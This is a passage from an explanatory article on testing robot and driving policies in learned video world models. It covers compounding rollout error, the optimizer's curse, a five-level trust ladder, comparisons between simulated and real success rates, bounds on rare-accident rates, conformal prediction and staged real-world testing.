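Part of the explanation is how training measures error. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.14% of a 640-by-360-pixel picture. If a model puts the ball in entirely the wrong place, fewer than 0.3% of the pixels are wrong, so a loss averaged over the picture barely rises. Slightly wrong grass across half the picture can raise the loss more, although only the ball matters to a robot that has to catch it.

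Some causes of motion, such as an object's mass, are also invisible. A full carton and an empty one look the same, and a model that sees only images can generate a convincing video of either being lifted. The video may be representative of how cartons move in general and still be wrong about how a particular carton will move.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible models from controllable ones, which also predict correctly how an intervention changes the outcome. It calls a model actionable only if its predictions measurably improve what an agent does. By these definitions, Physics-IQ and the study by Kang and colleagues test plausibility, because neither lets anyone choose an action. A test of controllability would start from one scene, carry out two different actions and check whether the model correctly predicts how the outcomes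 differ.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Even a model that responds correctly to each action makes small errors, and how fast they accumulate in a rollout depends on the system it simulates. Suppose a model's prediction is off by e at each step, and the system itself multiplies any existing difference by a factor L. If the total error after n steps is E(n), then at worst

E(n + 1) = L × E(n) + e

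Starting without any error, this gives e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After n steps it is

E(n) = e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

For L = 1 the sum is simply n × e. For any other L it equals e(L^n − 1)/(L − 1). Here are the results for a one-step error of 1 millimetre:

| Steps | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 20 mm | 187 mm |
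| 40 | 40 mm | 7.3 m |

L is about 1 for a box that stays where the robot puts it, since a box that starts a millimetre too far left ends up a millimetre too far left. L is above 1 when small errors grow, as with a pencil balanced on its tip, or a cup pushed by a finger near its edge, where a tiny shift decides whether the cup slides or tips over. L is below 1 when errors die out, as with a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. A real task usually mixes all three.

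The value of L also determines how much reducing the one-step error helps. If engineers halve that error to 0.5 millimetres, a model with L = 1 takes 40 steps instead of 20 to drift by 20 millimetres. A model with L = 1.2 takes just under 24 steps instead of 20 to drift by 187 millimetres.

The formula assumes that e stays the same, which is optimistic for video models. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models usually learn to continue real footage, but when they run, they have to continue their own output. If a model generates a slightly blurred bowl, that image is unlike anything in its training data, so its next prediction is worse, and within seconds the bowl can become a blob. Training on more real footage does not help, because that footage does not contain the model's own mistakes.

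Their remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts. The model generates up to nine short clips in a row, each based on the last, and then 16 alternative continuations. Training compares these continuations with the real recording and reinforces the closer ones. The retrained model beat the original in 98% of paired comparisons, and people preferred its videos 80% of the time. Both results measure resemblance to recordings of actions a robot took, so they do not show that the model got better at predicting the results of actions missing from the recordings. Nvidia also trained its new Cosmos models on their own generated history, according to O’Shei, and Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames so that small flaws matter less.

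Another remedy is to keep rollouts short. Dreamer 4 can do this because it also learns to estimate the reward that will come after a rollout ends, so it doesn't have to generate every frame leading up to that reward. The estimate can be wrong too, but its error doesn't build up over hundreds of generated frames.

An agent acting in the real world can also replan after each observation. If it restarts from a real camera image every five steps, the tabulated error for L = 1.2 never exceeds 7.4 millimetres, however long the task lasts. Restarting helps only if the robot can still correct its mistake, which it cannot do once the cup has fallen off the table. It also doesn't help a developer who tests a policy in the simulator before running it on a robot, because there are no real images to restart from.

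## How simulated outcomes are checked against reality

A developer who tests a robot policy in a learned simulator gets a success rate, but that rate may be unreliable because the simulator can generate a realistic video of the wrong outcome. The developer can check by carrying out the same actions in the real world and comparing the outcomes, but this is slow and sometimes dangerous, which is why the developer wanted to use a simulator.

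### Actions nobody took

A recording shows the result only of the action that was taken. If a driver brakes, there is no footage of a swerve from that moment to compare with a simulated one. Engineers can check the simulator against other recordings in which drivers did swerve, if there are enough of them. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) call this problem the action-coverage gap in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. A simulator learns from recordings of the actions that drivers or operators tended to choose, and the policy being tested may choose others.

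Simulated outcomes quickly become harder to check against recordings as plans get longer. Suppose a manoeuvre has five steps, and drivers choose each step a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Only one recording in 100,000 would then contain the whole manoeuvre. A simulator may still predict its outcome correctly by combining what it learned about the single steps, but a typical collection of recordings has too few examples to confirm that.

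### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, but it overrates the plan the planner picks by about 2.5.

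| Plans compared | Average error in the winner's favour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Searching is still worthwhile if the plans' true values differ enough, although the model overrates the top-ranked plan on average in every case. When the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the model overrates the top-ranked of 100 plans by about 1.8, but that plan is still about 1.8 better than the average plan. When the true values have a standard deviation of 3, the model overrates the top-ranked plan by only 0.8, and the plan is 7.1 better than average.

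A real trial helps check the chosen plan because its result played no part in the choice. Running the plan through the same model again adds little, because the model repeats its systematic errors. A second model would help if its errors were independent of the first model's, but models trained on the same recordings tend to make the same mistakes.

### A ladder of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Munich, proposed in July 2026 that a simulator should have to earn trust in five steps:

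- **L0, generation quality:** the videos look realistic and stay coherent.
- **L1, action-robust:** different actions lead to correspondingly different videos.
- **L2, envelope-declared:** the developer states the situations and rollout lengths for which the simulator's reactions match real ones, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them.
- **L3, failure-attributable:** when a test goes wrong, the developer can tell whether the policy or the simulator was at fault.
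- **L4, verdict-transfer-validated:** measurements show that, within the declared limits, policies that do well in the simulator also do well in reality.

A simulator must pass each level before it can qualify for the next. At L1, a simulated car turns left when told to, but it may take an icy bend as if the road were dry. Oefinger and colleagues therefore count verdicts from a simulator as evidence about the real world only at L2 or above.

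They tested the lower levels on two driving simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each simulator received commands for eight kinds of manoeuvre, in 400 clips altogether. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from each generated video. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real footage, and with a variant that is more sensitive to faults in motion.

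| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Car made the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Car ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had the better images, but Epona followed commands better on every measure, so a developer who chose by image quality would have picked the worse simulator for testing a driving policy. Epona still didn't follow commands well, given that the limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of an American lane and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers only about 44 metres in 3.2 seconds.

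Comparing two models shows that better image quality doesn't guarantee closer adherence to the commanded path, but not how often a model has one without the other. Vista's lead on the standard FVD was also small. More importantly, the test compared each path with the commanded path, not with what a real car would have done, so it covers only L0, L1 and a small part of L2. The higher levels need real-world data. Oefinger and colleagues say that no general method yet exists for declaring a training envelope and reliably detecting inputs outside it.

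Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, seem at first to contradict this result. They built a benchmark from 2,989 recordings of real robots, about half controlled by people and half by saved versions of a robot policy. They also analysed 324,000 short simulated segments from a public competition, joined into complete episodes. People scored each episode from 0 to 3. Across the competition entries, measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score, the highest of any group of measures.

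Part of that correlation is built into the score. An episode earns two points if its outcome, success or failure, matches the real one, and a third if the video is realistic and undistorted. Some measures of appearance were also misleading. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the score, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. Ma and colleagues conclude from the whole study that following actions over long rollouts matters more than short-term realism, which agrees with the Munich result.

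The actions given to a simulator can have almost no effect on its predictions. When one video model received the actions through a standard attention mechanism, its accuracy in following the robot's path was 0.162, compared with 0.158 for a version without actions. Supplying the actions as maps aligned with the picture raised the accuracy to 0.353.

### Success rates inside and outside the simulator

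The evidence for L4 comes from running the same policies in the model and in the environment it predicts. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator for robot tasks, as a stand-in for reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) and *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real robots.

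| Study | Compared with | Policies | Trials | Correlation | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO | 8 versions of one policy | 300 per version | 0.99 | 2.8 points on average, 7 at most |
| Liu and colleagues | LIBERO | Several versions of π0 and of π0.5 | 50 per task and version | 0.96 for π0, 0.91 for π0.5 | Too high before extra training, less so after |
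| Wang and colleagues | Real two-armed robot | Several versions of four policies | 20 starts per task | Strong and positive | Slightly too high in three of four tasks |
| Jain and colleagues | Real robot arm | π0.5 before and after fine-tuning | 20 per task | 0.87 after fine-tuning the simulator | Too low before fine-tuning |

The first two correlations are the highest, but they measure only how well one simulator imitates another. LIBERO makes it easy to run many trials from identical starting positions, though it may itself be wrong about a real kitchen. Davies and colleagues got about as close to LIBERO's results as their test could measure, since two independent sets of 300 trials in the same environment would differ by around three points through chance alone.

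They also tested a publicly released video model fine-tuned on LIBERO footage. Its correlation was nearly as high, at 0.91, but it scored the three best policies 12, 13 and 18 points too low. Those policies matter most to a developer choosing which version to keep.

Liu and colleagues began with a simulator that erred the other way, particularly for weak policies. Demonstrations mostly show success, so the researchers added recordings of a policy's own successes and failures. They also trained the model to produce complete rollouts that resemble recordings of the same actions.

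In the most informative test, a bowl was moved about 8 centimetres, outside the range of positions in this extra training. In LIBERO, a fixed policy that had succeeded in 17 of 25 trials before the move failed in all 25 afterwards. The original simulator predicted 36% success after the move, and the retrained one predicted 4%. In a second task, the same kind of shift lowered the real success rate from 84% to 68% and the retrained simulator's estimate from 92% to 76%. The estimate was 8 percentage points too high before and after the shift, but it correctly showed a 16-point drop.

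The real-robot studies are smaller and more relevant. Wang and colleagues trained a simulator for each task on about 600 recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. They drew the starting positions for their comparison from the simulator's training distribution, so their result doesn't show how the simulator would handle a new table or object.

Jain and colleagues found the opposite bias in simulators trained only on a general robot dataset, which underestimated success. Pouring coffee beans was especially hard to simulate. Of the simulators they compared, only the one they had fine-tuned on 50 recordings per task showed beans scattering across the table. That simulator's correlation of 0.87 is based on ten points, from two policies on five tasks, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.97.

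They also replayed recorded actions instead of letting the policy react to the simulated images. This isolates the simulator's errors, but it is an easier test than running a new policy because those errors can't change the actions that follow. If a simulator wrongly shows a cup in the gripper, a policy reacting to that image will move as if it were carrying the cup.

A developer can't correct for the bias with a standard discount, because its direction varies. The direction seems to depend on what the training data contain, so a new simulator needs its own comparison with real outcomes.

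A person or a trained network also has to judge whether a simulated video shows a success. Jain and colleagues used people, while Davies and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used trained networks. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to give their 0-to-3 score. Its scores matched people's exactly on 88% of videos and came within one point on 99%, which they call near-perfect agreement. But scores of 1 and 2 differ in whether the simulated outcome was right, so a one-point error can reverse that judgment.

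### Policies trained inside the simulator

In two of these studies, the simulator did not overrate policies trained inside it, although overrating should be clearest there because training is a long search for whatever the simulator rewards. Davies and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps entirely inside their simulator, which then estimated the policy's success rate at 71.9%, slightly below the 73.2% the policy achieved in LIBERO.

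Liu and colleagues used LIBERO to replay actions that a policy had chosen during simulated training. Over 50 rounds, agreement between simulated and replayed outcomes rose from 70 to 86 out of 100, measured by macro-F1, which gives successes and failures equal weight. If the policy had been learning to exploit the simulator, agreement should have fallen, as it did when GPT-6 Sol judged proposals for training language models. However, these runs were short, and a longer run gives the policy more chances to find a simulator error it can exploit.

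The same team also tried the trained policies on a real two-armed robot, with 200 trials for each policy. The starting policy succeeded in 31% of trials. Training in the flawed original simulator still raised this to 39%, and training in the improved one raised it to 51%. The trials did not test whether either simulator could have predicted these success rates.

### Ranking policies and predicting risk

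A simulator that adds 15 points to every policy's success rate would rank the policies perfectly and have a correlation of 1 with reality, even though every prediction would be 15 points too high. A simulator that halves the differences between policies' success rates would also have a correlation of 1.

Neither error matters much to a developer choosing which of ten saved versions to try on the robot first. Wang and colleagues recommend their simulator for this purpose, and their results support it when one policy is much better than another. But both errors matter when deciding whether a robot may work near people. If two policies cause accidents in 2% and 4% of real runs, and the simulator predicts 0.2% and 0.4%, it ranks them correctly but understates the danger tenfold.

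Success rates also give little information about harm. A robot that misses a cup and one that spills hot coffee on someone both count as failures. The comparisons above did not separate the two, so even if simulated and real success rates matched perfectly, the accident rate would still be unknown.

### How many trials a rare accident takes

If each trial has an independent probability p of an accident, the chance of n trials without one is

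(1 − p)^n

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without an accident | Accident rate they cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 20 | almost 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Even if none ends in an accident, 20 trials per task, the number in both real-robot comparisons, therefore cannot rule out an accident rate of about one in seven. Liu and colleagues report no emergency stops or equipment failures in 600 real trials, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be one in 200. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of another robot policy in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, three million trials would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work for one person. A single accident would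 raise the required number of trials to about 4.7 million.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, so a thousand runs with the same mug on the same table provide little evidence about what would happen with a wine glass.

Simulated trials are cheap, but they don't get around the problem. Three million clean runs limit the accident rate in the simulator, and the real rate can be higher:

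p(real accident) ≤ p(simulated accident) + p(real accident that the simulator misses)

Only real trials can measure the last term. If engineers pair 3,000 real trials with simulations of the same actions and find no accident that the simulator missed, it could still miss an accident in one of every 1,000 trials. Adding more simulations can't lower their upper bound on the real accident rate below that.

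Engineers can reduce the number of test journeys they need by creating dangerous conditions on purpose. Suppose a warehouse robot encounters oil on the floor in one of every 10,000 journeys. If it completes 300 test journeys over oil without an accident, its accident rate on oil is at most 1%, so oil causes an accident in at most one journey in a million. Showing this with ordinary journeys would take three million of them. However, the test covers only oil, and engineers need to know how often spills occur to calculate the accident rate across all journeys.

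A simulator can help find such conditions even if its percentages are unreliable, because a simulated accident gives engineers something specific to test, carefully, on the real machine. A false alarm wastes some of their time. The more dangerous error is an accident that can happen in reality but never appears in the simulator, since no amount of simulated testing will reveal it. A proof of safety within a world model likewise can't rule out accidents that the model fails to predict.

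### Knowing when to distrust a prediction

A simulator would be safer to use if it flagged the predictions that are likely to be wrong. For L2, Oefinger and colleagues suggest two existing techniques, conformal prediction and disagreement among several models.

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a margin for the next prediction. For a robot that pushes objects across a table, it could work like this:

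1. Engineers carry out 99 pushes and measure how far each object ends up from its predicted position.
2. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 3 centimetres.
3. For the next push, they predict that the object will stop within 3 centimetres of its simulated position.

This prediction has at least a 90% chance of being right. When the new error is ranked with the old ones from smallest to largest, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in any of the first 90 it is no larger than the 90th. This holds however accurate the simulator is, but a less accurate one gets a wider margin.

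The method assumes that the new push comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A planner violates this condition by choosing pushes whose predicted results look unusually good. Engineers can calibrate on pushes that the planner chose, but they need new trials whenever the planner changes. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. If one object in ten is heavy, the margin could hold for every light object and fail for every heavy one. Covering rare accidents still takes many real trials, since guaranteeing a finite margin that fails at most once in a million cases requires at least 999,999 of them.

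Measuring disagreement between models is an easier check. A team trains perhaps five simulators on the same data from different random starting points and compares their predictions. The simulators should agree where data are plentiful, but they often extrapolate differently in unfamiliar situations, so a wide spread is a warning that the predictions may be unreliable. A planner can subtract a multiple of the spread from each plan's predicted value, which makes it less likely to pick a plan whose value one model happens to overestimate.

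This technique is not guaranteed to catch errors, and it misses those caused by the data themselves. Five models trained on the hospital records without the severity column would all predict that the treatment makes recovery less likely. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though wide disagreement is still a good reason for caution.

Either technique can be used to decide when the simulator should refuse to give a verdict. For example, a developer could measure how unusual each of 1,000 familiar cases is and have the simulator refuse any case more unusual than 95% of them. The simulator would then needlessly refuse about 5% of familiar cases. This rule doesn't guarantee that it will refuse any particular share of unfamiliar cases, because a case can be unusual in a way the measure ignores. The developer also has to measure the situation and the action together,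 because hard acceleration at a red light is rare in driving data even though red lights and hard acceleration are each common.

Refusals can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a simulator refuses 200 of 1,000 tests and shows 8 failures in the other 800. The failure rate among the completed tests is 1%, but the rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, even if every verdict is correct. The refused cases are also likely to include the hardest ones.

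### Real tests in stages

Some real testing is unavoidable, but engineers can arrange it so that early failures do little damage. At first, people stay in control while the simulator predicts the results of their actions. This doesn't check its predictions for the actions the policy would have chosen. The policy can then act in an empty room, moving slowly and handling soft objects with someone at the stop button, before it moves on to faster work or more crowded spaces.

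By the 3/n rule, the accident rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean trials. That may be acceptable if the worst likely accident is a broken cup, but not if it is a broken wrist. The number of clean trials needed at each stage therefore depends on how much harm is possible in the next one.

Developers learn more from these trials if they record the simulator's forecast before each one. They can also have the robot choose at random among actions they already consider safe, which rules out confounding and provides results for actions the policy would rarely take. When a trial fails, they can replay its actions in the simulator. The simulator's prediction was wrong if it shows a success, but the policy is more likely at fault if it shows the same failure.

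Staged tests certify a particular policy only under the conditions tested, so a clean record from the summer may not apply to a warehouse with wet floors in winter. It also may not apply after an update, because retraining can change how a robot behaves in situations the update wasn't meant to affect. A company that updates its policy every week has to start a new test record every week, unless it can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.
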